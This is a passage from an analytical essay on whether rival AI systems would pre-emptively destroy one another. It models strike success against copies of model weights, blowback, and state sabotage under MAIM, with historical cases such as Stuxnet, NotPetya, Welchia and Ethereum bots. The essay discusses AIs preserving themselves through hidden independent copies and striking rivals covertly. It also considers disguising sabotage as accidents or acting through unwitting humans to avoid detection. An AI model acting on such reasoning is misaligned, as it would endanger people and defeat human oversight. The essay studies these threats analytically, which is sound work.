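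Korhonen also argues that preventive attacks are self-defeating, because destroying a civilization that can never be a threat brings no security, and one that can be a threat may hit back. This argument does not cover a rival that is harmless today but will be dangerous later, which is the kind that strong civilizations mostly attacked in Ou's simulation. Korhonen answers that the attack would come too late. Even with a million civilizations in the galaxy, the average distance between them would be about 200 light-years, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived. A weak AI on Earth has no such protection, since a digital strike arrives in a fraction of a second, so it has to rely on being hard to erase.

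### What a strike on an AI has to remove

An AI's ability to act rests on four things:

- **Running copies.** A commercial model may run on thousands of servers at once. Shutting them all down stops its work until somebody starts it again.
- **Stored weights.** These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model with a trillion of them takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one pocket-sized drive.
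- **Access to computing power.** The weights do nothing without suitable chips and electricity, but an owner who loses one data centre can often rent space in another.
- **People willing to restart it.** Engineers can reload a stored model. If they have lost the weights, they can use the saved code and data to train a similar one.

An attacker can succeed by stopping the running copies and permanently removing any one of the other three, although destroying the weights may still leave people free to train a replacement. Whether the replacement counts as the same rival depends on why the old system was a threat. If the threat came from its goals, a replacement with different goals may be acceptable, but if it came from competition for chips, the attack delays that competition only by the months that training takes.

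Destroying every copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 is hopeless, because anyone can download the weights and nobody knows how many copies exist. The weights of a closed commercial model are easier to destroy. Each copy gives thieves another chance to steal them, so the owner has a reason to keep few copies in few places.

The easiest way for an AI to destroy a closed rival model may be to convince the company that owns it that the model is dangerous. The company might then switch the model off and refuse to restart it, as some of the AIs in titotal's essay hope when they report one another to humans. The accuser would not need to break into anything, but humans would make the decision, and they might investigate the accuser as well.

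### How copies change the odds

Suppose a rival has n independent copies, any of which is enough to restore it, and the attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.9. The probability q that a strike succeeds is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five copies and 0.43 for eight. If both sides are equally well backed up and the base threat is 10%, striking is risk-dominant only if q is above 0.45, so eight copies are enough to make restraint the safer choice.

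An attacker that succeeds 99% of the time against each copy is much harder to stop. The rival would need 80 copies to bring q below 0.45. Independence matters even more. The last column of this table assumes that all the copies sit with one provider or behind one password, and that the attacker has a 30% chance of gaining control of that provider or password, and so of every copy. It also assumes that an attacker who fails to do this has to take the copies one by one at the 90% rate.

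| Copies | q at 90% for each copy | q at 99% for each copy | q at 90% with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Adding copies that share the weakness can never bring q below 0.30. If the rival has eight copies behind the same password, adding a ninth there lowers q only from 0.60 to 0.57. If the rival instead puts the ninth somewhere unconnected to the others, and the attacker has an even chance of finding it, q falls to 0.30.

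The attacker also has to know how many copies there are. If there is a 40% chance that a copy exists that it doesn't know about, q cannot exceed 0.6, even if it destroys every copy it does know about. It may not even be able to tell whether it has succeeded, since its list of remaining targets would be empty even if a copy survived on a drive in storage.

Backups can make matters worse if only one side has them. Suppose one AI has eight independent copies and its rival has only one. A strike on the first succeeds with probability 0.43, and a strike on the second with probability 0.9. If strikes require almost no resources, the AI with one copy should strike only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 57%. For the AI with eight copies, the threshold is just 10%, because its backups protect it from the consequences of a failed attack and leave its rival as easy to destroy as before.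 Anyone who wants to prevent such a strike should therefore care most about backups for the AI with fewer copies.

### What past attacks left intact

No AI is known to have tried to erase another, but people have attacked machines and data on a large scale, both digitally and physically. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it had destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. The security company Symantec later found signs that its makers had worked on it since 2005. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and went on enriching uranium, so years of preparation by what was probably a state produced a modest delay.

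The NotPetya malware did far more damage. It spread around the world from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and made the data on infected computers unusable. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which its chairman said took ten days. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, Maersk had about 150 servers that held the directory of its network's users and permissions, and each served as a backup for the others. The malware wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that server.

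Maersk's experience fits the last column of the table. The roughly 150 copies were connected and had the same weaknesses, so together they gave little more protection than one. One copy survived because an accident, which an attacker could not have planned for, had made it independent of the others. A defender can create the same independence on purpose by keeping a copy on an unplugged drive.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit several Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting did further damage. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept apart so that one failure does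 not affect them all. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones and put the whole region out of service. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that Amazon gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground sites.

But most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Those who lost data permanently had stored it only at the sites that were hit. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that separate zones offer limited protection when several facilities in one region are physically destroyed. The zones were built to withstand fires and power failures, which rarely strike two sites at once, but an enemy can choose to hit all of them.

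In all three cases, the attack destroyed a great deal but the victim carried on. These cases are weak evidence about a more determined attacker, because none of the attackers tried to find and destroy every copy of one thing. But they suggest that the number of copies matters less than whether a single cause can reach them all.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The chance of destroying each copy depends partly on computer security, which AI is changing quickly. The best evidence that this change favours defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a few large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian firms without access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed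 and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

That share fell because defenders found many more flaws that nobody had exploited, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Finding unused flaws still helps, since a later attacker could have used some of them. But Mosk's data do not show attackers succeeding less often than before.

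Other figures suggest that attackers have the advantage. Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It* reports that in the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers exploited a flaw on average seven days before a fix existed. This is compatible with Mosk's figures, because Mandiant investigates break-ins, where attackers have already used a flaw, while Mosk counted every disclosed flaw, most of which nobody exploits. Mandiant's cases also predate Mythos. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research finding that one kind of attack, hiding flaws in proposed software fixes, costs a thousandth as much to carry out as to defend against. Automated defences caught about 62% of these attempts. The paper predicts that AI will restore the balance in the long run, but warns that defensive AI agents can themselves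 be attacked.

AI agents have also competed against each other in 23 hacking contests. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws they were given, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, their success rate fell to 15.2%, and the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

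To annihilate a rival, an attacker must destroy every copy, because the defender needs only one to survive. This reverses the usual description of security, in which the defender must prevent every intrusion and the attacker needs to find only one way in. If each of eight copies independently had only a 15% chance of surviving, the attacker would still have just a 27% chance of destroying all eight. Defenses can therefore be good enough to prevent annihilation even when break-ins are common.

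Access to the best models may matter more than whether AI favours attack or defence in general. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software with few security staff and cannot use AI defences, although their attackers can use AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point to countries that lose access to frontier models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. Among AI rivals, a leading system at a well-defended company might be hard for its equals to break into, while an escaped copy on a neglected server would be easy to break into. Strong systems could then strike weak ones easily and reliably, which is the condition that drove pre-emption in Ou's second simulation. The balance may shift again with the next generation of models. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*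 (2026) calls the possible changes "significant and difficult to measure".

### Why a perfect attack is hard to hide

The silent war that A. Nobody describes requires strikes that destroy every copy of a rival AI without being noticed. A commenter on the essay objected that these aims conflict. An AI can be sure of its rival's structure and weak points only if it breaks in to look, and the rival may detect the intrusion. If it relies on guesses instead, the attack may fail. Physically destroying offline backups would also be highly visible.

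A. Nobody replied that people might see the physical attacks without learning who was behind them, because the AI could act through people who did not know they were working for it, or make sabotage look like accidents. This reply addresses only the point about backups. A rival that discovers an intruder mapping its systems can make the map useless by moving its copies and changing its passwords, even if it does not know who sent the intruder.

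Suppose an attacker relying on guesses has a 70% chance of destroying each of its rival's eight copies. Its chance of destroying all eight is then 6%. Inspecting each copy first raises the chance of destroying it to 95%, but each inspection has a 5% chance of alerting the rival, which then moves everything to safety. The attacker has a 66% chance of completing the inspections unnoticed and, if it does, a 66% chance of destroying all eight copies, so its overall chance of success is 44%. Inspection helps a great deal, but the attacker is still more likely to fail than to succeed. The defender can make inspection riskier by adding decoys. Korhonen suggests that advanced civilizations might do something similar in space, imitating weak ones to draw out anyone who attacks the weak.

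The same reader asked why an AI would wait for a perfect strike. Knocking out a rival's running copies would give the attacker a head start while the rival restored its backups. A weaker AI that expected a stronger one to attack later might strike early to force it to abandon its preparations and defend itself. In reply, A. Nobody argued that a failed attack would mean extinction for the weaker side, so an AI would take the risk only if waiting were clearly worse. But a weak AI that believed the rest of the essay would think waiting was clearly worse. If rivals do attack each other, many of the attacks would probably be hasty, partial and easy to notice, as in titotal's account.

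### When a delay is enough

Most strikes that fail to destroy a rival would still set it back, but a short setback by itself is worth little. If a rival stands still for four weeks while the attacker keeps doubling its capability every 3.6 months, the attacker's capability relative to the rival's rises by 19%. But the strike also gives the rival proof that it has an enemy, and a reason to add more copies and strike back.

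Delaying a rival by weeks is valuable when something decisive will happen in that time. In the earlier example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the rival survives a 30-day attack because its defence is ready on day 25. If a preliminary strike delays the defence by six days, it will be ready on day 31, a day too late. A delay would also be valuable if the two AIs were competing for something only one of them could get, such as control of a new cluster of chips, and the winner could keep the loser out afterwards.

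An attacker can count such cases towards its chance of success. Take the rival with eight independent copies, where q is 0.43. If a strike that leaves survivors gives the attacker a 20% chance of finishing the rival off before it recovers, the overall chance rises to 0.54, which makes striking risk-dominant again. Even a 4% chance would be enough. Against a rival with 20 copies, the attacker would need a 38% chance of finishing off the survivors. A few backups therefore offer less protection than the simple calculation suggests, and the speed of recovery matters as well as whether recovery is possible. A drive in a vault keeps the weights safe, but an AI that needs a month to restart from it may have lost the contest by then.

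An attacker could also try to keep a rival disabled with repeated strikes. Each new strike would have to get past defences the rival had repaired since the last one, and would give investigators more evidence.

### The proposal that states sabotage each other's AI projects

States may want only to delay a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build AI facilities far from cities, and let others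 see more of what happens inside them.

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival because of what the rival does, whereas in the dark forest a civilization strikes first because the rival exists. A state that stays within the limits is supposed to be safe. The threat also works only if rivals know about it in advance, so hiding it would be pointless.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.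 Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI down in this way.

A six-month delay, which is Delaney's test, is much easier to achieve than permanent destruction, but at METR's rate a leader delayed that long would still miss growth by a factor of about 3.2. For a state that fears falling behind, this could be enough to keep the gap from becoming decisive. A state that wanted the rival project gone would need more than a delay, since the engineers, the methods and probably some of the weights would survive.

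Several of the weak points Delaney reviews concern the threat of sabotage itself. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but an AI project has no clear point at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. A state could therefore expand its training runs gradually without giving its rivals a clear occasion to respond. The saboteur would also fear retaliation, and the target might think the saboteur was bluffing. Delaney replies to some of these objections that uncertainty about where the limit lies can also deter, and that a state could show it is serious by starting with small acts of sabotage.

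Sabotage might also fail because the leader could move its training into fortified underground data centres or spread it over many sites, protecting the project much as independent copies protect a single model. Delaney points out that AI computing is currently concentrated in a few places, and that fortifying or dispersing it would take time and money, perhaps enough for the rival to catch up. Stopping a training run is also easier than erasing a finished model, because the run needs a huge number of chips working together, while a finished model needs only one surviving file and somewhere to run it. The proposal is therefore most plausible before a dangerous system exists.

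Better security protects a model from theft and digital sabotage, but a rival that can no longer interfere quietly may turn to missiles. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with less than the highest level of computer security, so that a cyberattack remains possible as a less violent option. People who would rather see the United States race ahead should want the opposite. The advice for MAIM's supporters would keep a conflict between states limited, but it would also leave the AI systems in those data centres easier for one another to attack.

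## How shared machines and supplies change the choice to strike

A civilization could destroy another's planet light-years away and keep all of its own factories and power, because the two share nothing that a weapon could break. Rival AIs use chips from the same few makers, often in the same buildings, so an AI that strikes a rival may also harm itself. This could be a strong reason for restraint. But programs on shared machines have been deleting and stealing from one another for more than twenty years, and states that share a border fight more often than states that don't.

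### A few suppliers for everyone

Most AI chips come from designers such as Nvidia, which usually pay TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's lead is larger in the most advanced ones.

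TSMC has even fewer suppliers to choose from. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest patterns on a chip. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. If a war stopped production at TSMC or ASML, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all run short of new chips.

Chinese developers would lose less from an attack on the chip factories that everyone else depends on. Export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC makes AI chips with older equipment. Its total revenue still grew by 20% in one quarter. Controls meant to slow a rival down can therefore leave it with less to lose from such an attack.

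The damage from losing a chip factory would also come slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working. An AI that expected to defeat its rival within weeks would hardly be affected before the contest was over. Dependence on the factory therefore restrains an AI mainly if it cares about the years afterwards.

### Competitors that rent from one another

Some competing AI systems share buildings as well as suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with SpaceX in February 2026. It then began renting computing capacity to two competitors, Google and Anthropic, as Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. Anthropic had been rationing its Claude models at busy hours because it was short of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month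 once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer.

Google also rents computing capacity to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models. Amazon and Google both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). In July, Anthropic was reportedly discussing a $10 billion data center lease with Meta, another competitor (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the total in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* with $750 billion for OpenAI, and notes that Nvidia is on both sides.

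These ties can loosen within months. Either party can give notice on one of the SpaceX agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027, and both could be over by the end of May. Anthropic is also in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data centre developer, which The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. A company has ordinary business reasons to do this, but an AI system that moves to its own machines also has less to lose from an attack on the ones it used to share.

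The ties are also between companies, and an AI may not value them as its owner does. If Claude stopped running, SpaceX would lose billions of dollars in rent, but Grok would lose nothing and might get the empty machines. An AI that decided for itself whether to strike would consider the lost rent only if it cared about its owner's income or if its owner needed the money to keep it running.

### How much an outage takes away

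On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within the same few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but rarely hit all three services at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceX's AI division disrupted some Grok services for about three and a half hours, and that the division apologized to its "impacted compute partners". The article also reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error.

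The Memphis failure might explain why Claude and Grok went down together, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers have identified no common cause. The timing may have been a coincidence.

An earlier outage did have one cause, a faulty file that spread through the systems of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X for several hours. The models themselves were undamaged, and most service returned the same day.

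Outages like these would do little to discourage a strike. For an AI that expects to last 20 months, three and a half hours is about 0.02% of its remaining time. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou's simulated civilizations often struck weaker ones when a strike took 0.05% of the survival value, and almost stopped when it took 5%. An outage would have to last a month to take 5% of the AI's remaining time. Shared services matter to the decision only if a strike would damage them so badly that repairs took weeks.

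### Blowback and entanglement

**Blowback** is damage that a strike does to the attacker through things both sides depend on. The NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, also spread into Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft. Its makers either did not foresee this or were not deterred by it.

The political scientist Joseph Nye uses "entanglement" for the wider condition in which two states depend on each other so much that even a successful attack would seriously harm the attacker. He treats it as one of four things that can discourage a cyberattack, alongside the threat of punishment, good defences, and norms that make an attacker look bad. Entanglement works even if nobody ever finds out who attacked, which punishment and norms do not, and even if the victim cannot hit back. This makes it especially relevant to the dark-forest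 argument, in which the attacker hopes to leave no one able to retaliate.

Nye gives an example from 2009, when China's army urged the government to sell off part of its enormous dollar reserves in retaliation for an American arms sale to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China itself would lose a great deal, and its view prevailed. North Korea, which trades little with the rest of the world, would have less reason to hold back.

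Dependence can also provoke an attack. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan relied on American exports, and the United States cut them off. Japan's leaders chose a very risky war because they feared the embargo would ruin the country. Mutual dependence restrains a state as long as it expects the supplies to keep coming, but if it expects to lose them anyway, it gives up little by attacking. An AI that rents machines from a rival's owner might reason the same way if it learned that the owner was about to end the lease.

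### Adding blowback to the striking threshold

In Ou's formula, the strike cost K includes blowback. The striking threshold is r* = 1 − q + K/(qM). The more of its survival value M an AI would lose through blowback, the surer it has to be of an attack before striking first makes sense. The table assumes that strike success q is 0.7, the base threat is 10%, and blowback is the only part of K. The last column converts blowback into lost time for an AI that expects to last 20 months.

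| Blowback as a share of M | Striking threshold r* | Share of otherwise peaceful rivals that must be ready to strike before striking first pays | Equivalent time out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 22% | None |
| 5% | 0.37 | 30% | 1 month |
| 10% | 0.44 | 38% | 2 months |
| 17.5% | 0.55 | 50% | 3.5 months |
| 30% | 0.73 | 70% | 6 months |
| 49% | 1.00 | 100% | 9.8 months |

If blowback from a strike would do the attacker damage worth a tenth of its survival, striking is justified only when the chance of being attacked exceeds 0.44, up from 0.30. This makes striking harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. As before, striking stops being risk-dominant when blowback reaches 17.5%, and at 49% even certainty of being attacked doesn't justify it. Only the expected loss matters, so a one-in-five chance of losing half of everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth.

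The amount of sharing alone does not determine the first column. Blowback is large only when the attacker has to damage something shared to reach its target, as with a missile aimed at a data centre, or when it cannot control how far the damage spreads, as with a worm like NotPetya. A careful digital strike may cause almost no blowback, even between two AIs running in the same building, because one can delete the other's files without harming the building.

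Sharing can also make a strike more likely to succeed, because an attacker already inside a provider's systems can more easily reach a rival that uses the same provider. If this raises q from 0.7 to 0.9 and blowback takes a tenth of M, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.1/0.9, or about 0.21. The threshold for two AIs that share nothing is 0.30, so in this case sharing makes a first strike easier to justify.

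The 49% limit also rests on the assumption that only the AI's own strike would damage what both AIs depend on. Suppose instead that an attack by either side would ruin it. An AI then has little reason to spare a power grid that it expects its rival to wreck. If an AI certain of being attacked waits, it has a 70% chance of dying and a 30% chance of surviving with the damage, for an expected loss of about 85% of M. If it strikes first, it has a 21% chance of dying and a 79% chance of surviving with the damage, for an expected loss of about 60%. It should therefore strike, and the threshold is about 0.70 instead of 1.

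Rivals also seldom depend equally on shared machines and supplies. If one AI would lose 40% of M through blowback and the other only 10%, their thresholds are 0.87 and 0.44, respectively. The more independent AI is more likely to attack. The other has reason to worry when it sees its rival building separate data centres, although a company might build them only to save money.

### Malware that deletes its competitors

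When rival malicious programs share a machine and nobody enforces rules between them, one may delete the other. In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw. According to CBS News, Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

Welchia did a lot of damage as it spread, though it looked helpful. It disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, and travellers in Vancouver had to queue for manual check-in. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm nearly stopped web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers. A Navy officer quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called this an "unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning that the worm had swamped the network with traffic.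 The Navy network had escaped Blaster, so the apparent cure did more harm there than Blaster had. The harm did not stop Welchia's author, who probably didn't need the Navy's or Air Canada's network.

A longer fight followed in early 2004. New versions of the Netsky worm removed two other worms, Bagle and MyDoom, from the computers they infected. Bagle's authors released nine versions within days, and MyDoom's authors released one that Netsky could not disable, according to The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004). The worms' authors also left messages for one another in their code. eWeek's *Virus Spitfires* (2004) printed one from Bagle's authors to Netsky's: "dont ruine our bussiness, wanna start a war?"

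That message gives a fair idea of what the fight was about. A security analyst told the NZ Herald that spammers were probably behind MyDoom and Bagle, because many versions left a way for someone to get back into the computer and use it to send junk mail. He thought Netsky's author had no interest in profit and might have been jealous of the attention. The feud turned out to be at least partly real, though another analyst had told The Register that it could be a cover for something else. German police arrested Netsky's author, a student, that May, and he said he had set out to write a virus that would remove MyDoom and Bagle.

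SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a program that the security company found on 28 April 2026. PCPJack breaks into poorly protected cloud servers, where one of its first steps is to find and delete tools belonging to a criminal group called TeamPCP. It then installs itself, steals passwords and keys, and tries to spread. The stolen data it sends to its operator includes a field named "PCP replaced", which lets the operator count how often it has removed TeamPCP's tools. As a simple precaution against harming its own side, it also carries a list of addresses to leave alone, which SentinelOne takes to be the operator's own servers.

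In all these cases except Welchia's accidental damage, the attackers kept the shared machine working because a broken computer can't send spam or supply new passwords. This protected the computer but not the competing programs on it. PCPJack's operator loses nothing by removing TeamPCP's tools and gains sole use of the server.

The deletions did not wipe out the rivals, however. When Netsky removed its competitors from one computer in 2004, they kept running on many others, and each deletion prompted their authors to release new versions. PCPJack identifies TeamPCP's tools by names that researchers had already published, so renamed tools might survive. There is also little sign that any of the attackers acted out of fear of being destroyed. They seem to have wanted the machines, the money or the attention.

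TeamPCP's attacks show how shared software can lead an attacker to many targets. In February 2026, the group compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, which let it reach LiteLLM, a free library that passes requests to the models of competing AI companies. An attack on one model's users through that library would have reached the users of the others too. Sharing would have increased both the attacker's access and the risk of blowback.

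### Ethereum's public queue

Ethereum may be the closest thing to a dark forest on shared computers. It is a blockchain on which people trade digital money and run small programs called smart contracts. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger. A new transaction normally waits in a public queue until someone adds it to a block of ledger entries. In 2020, miners did this, and they could choose the order of transactions within a block.

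That August, Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm tried to rescue about $12,000 in tokens that a stranger had sent to the wrong place, as they recount in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*. The tokens sat in a contract belonging to the exchange Uniswap, and anyone who called one of the contract's functions could take them. Nobody had noticed in about eight hours. But a rescuer's request for the tokens would appear in the public queue, and Robinson had heard of bots that watch the queue for profitable transactions, copy them, put in their own address and get the copies processed first.

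The rescuers tried to hide the rescue by splitting it into two transactions. The first would activate their own contract, and the second would use that contract to collect the tokens. A bot that tested the second transaction alone would find that it failed and, they hoped, ignore it. For this to work, both had to go into the same block. The service they used to submit transactions kept rejecting the second one because it looked certain to fail. Working past midnight and under pressure, they let it slip into a later block. Within seconds, a bot had analyzed the second transaction and taken the tokens.

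Paradigm advised anyone in the same position to avoid the queue by giving the transaction directly to a miner. A few weeks later, a group of security researchers found about $9.6 million exposed in a faulty contract. They gave their transaction directly to a large mining pool, which helped them move the money to safety before any bot could see the transaction.

Private channels soon became a business. In early 2021, the research group Flashbots opened a system that let traders send transactions and sealed bids straight to miners. Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022, and specialized firms now assemble most blocks and receive many transactions privately. The analytics company Blocknative estimated in 2024 that about 30% of transactions went through private channels and used roughly half of the network's computing capacity. Ordinary users can hide a trade from the bots by changing a setting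 in their wallet.

Keeping transactions private did not remove the need for trust, because someone still has to relay them. In 2024, American prosecutors charged two brothers with tricking a relay into revealing transactions early, and with taking about $25 million from trading bots in roughly 12 seconds. If the charge is right, the bots lost the money in much the same way as the people they usually exploit. The jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025.

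Ethereum supports the case for silence better than the case for pre-emption. Revealing an opportunity there really can mean losing it at once, and hiding it works. But the bots rob people without destroying them, and would gain nothing by doing so, since a user who survives may come back with another trade. Here is how the malware rivalries and Ethereum compare with the premises of the dark-forest argument:

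| Premise | Competing malware | Ethereum's bots |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals put survival first | No: their authors wanted money or attention | No: they want profit |
| Rivals compete for finite resources | Yes, for control of a computer | Yes, since only one can take each opportunity |
| Nobody can verify intentions | True, but it hardly matters, as attackers strike for gain | The same |
| Delay prevents trust | No | No, though a theft takes only seconds |
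| A weak rival can overtake unnoticed | Possible, but not the motive | Not the motive |
| A quiet rival is hard to find | Only until someone publishes its file names | Yes for a private transaction, no for a public one |
| A strike is cheap and final | Cheap, but final only on one computer | Cheap, and final for the money but not for its owner |
| A strike does not harm its author | Usually true | True of one theft, false of anything that breaks Ethereum |
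| Nobody punishes the striker | Rivals rarely can, though police sometimes do | The software allows the copying, and courts rarely step in |

Everyone who profits from Ethereum needs it to keep working, since their winnings would be worthless if people lost confidence in it. Even so, Paradigm warned that miners might start rewriting recent blocks to capture profits that others had already taken, which would make the whole ledger unstable. A miner who did this would bear only part of the harm. If rewriting a block earned it $1 million but lowered the total value of everyone's holdings by $10 million, a miner with 2% of those holdings would lose $200,000 and come out $800,000 ahead. Shared dependence restrains an attacker only to the extent of its own stake, so it may work better between two large AIs than among hundreds of small ones.

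### Why neighbouring states fight more often

States have far more to lose from war than a spammer does, and neighbouring states often share rivers, roads and trade. Neighbours still fight each other more than distant states do. In a 1992 study of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, the political scientist Stuart Bremer reported that war was about 35 times as likely to begin between two states that shared a land border as between two that were not neighbours. When he took account of alliances, wealth, democracy and military strength, a shared border was still the best predictor of war.

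The figure does not mean that moving two countries together would make them 35 times as warlike. Most distant pairs, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, could hardly fight if they wanted to. Researchers have therefore argued about what the border itself contributes. In 1995 John Vasquez set out three possible explanations: neighbours can reach each other easily, they deal with each other more and so have more to quarrel about, or they want the same land. He thought the evidence favoured the third.

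In 2010, William Reed and Daichi Chiba asked whether neighbours fight more because they differ from other pairs of states in things like trade, alliances and military balance, or because they react differently to the same conditions. They found that both played a part but attributed most of the gap to different reactions, so trade or an even balance of power may not affect neighbours as it affects distant states. In 2012, Andrew Owsiak found that neighbours who had settled their borders by agreement had fewer armed disputes, which fits Vasquez's view. But states that get on well may also find it easier to agree on a border, so the settlement may not be the only cause of the peace.

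The three explanations have different implications for AI rivals. If ease of reach causes conflict, Earth is more dangerous than space, but almost any two AIs on the internet can easily reach each other, so reach does little to predict which of them will fight. If frequent dealings cause conflict, the trade that was supposed to build trust also creates occasions for conflict. If land is the cause, its equivalent for AIs is chips or electricity, and the risk depends on whether two AIs want the same supply and whether they have a settled division that both accept.

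Wars between neighbours still give only weak support to the dark-forest argument. Most end with both states surviving and the border either moved or restored. This suggests that closeness makes rivals fight over how much each gets, rather than try to exterminate each other on sight.

### When sharing restrains and when it provokes

Whether sharing makes AI rivals safer depends on how much of the shared thing a strike would destroy and whether the winner could take the loser's part of what remains. A chip factory is delicate, so a missile would ruin it for everybody. But a digital strike can leave rented servers running for any surviving rival to use.

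In the earlier example, an AI that wanted resources for its goal achieved half its goal with half the resources, and an attack with q = 0.7 was worth 0.745 to it, compared with 0.5 for sharing peacefully. If the attack also destroys a fraction f of all the resources, it is worth 0.745 × (1 − f), which is more than 0.5 unless f is above about 33%. If only a tenth is lost, attacking is worth 0.67. For an AI motivated purely by fear, blowback of 17.5% was enough to make restraint risk-dominant, even with a base threat of 10%, so deterring an AI that wants its rival's share takes almost twice as much.

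An AI's choice to strike also depends on its goals. Two AIs that could each achieve 90% of their goals with half the resources would have strong reason to keep a shared cloud running, as long as neither feared the other too much. Two AIs that would always benefit from more chips would be in much the same position as PCPJack and TeamPCP.

The owner of the machines can change this by deciding who gets a destroyed AI's share. Suppose a cloud provider's contracts require it to leave that share idle or give it to somebody unconnected with any of the rivals. An attacker that wins then keeps only the half it already had. It has a 79% chance of surviving the exchange, so an attack is worth 0.395, while leaving the rival alone is worth 0.5. The provider would not have to work out who struck, because the rule would apply to every surviving rival. But it would have to turn away paying customers during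 a chip shortage, and it might have its own AI that could use the chips.

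## Who else would see a strike and could respond

A cloud provider can reduce what an attacker could gain by keeping a destroyed AI's machines away from the survivors. Others could do much more. A company can switch off an AI that has attacked another, a court can order the company to do so, and a third AI may decide that the attacker is dangerous and strike it. A **witness** is a third party that may learn of a strike and respond to it, whether or not the striker knows it exists. Earth has many witnesses, but in 2026 some took months to learn what AI agents had done, and they mostly acted against the companies that owned the agents.

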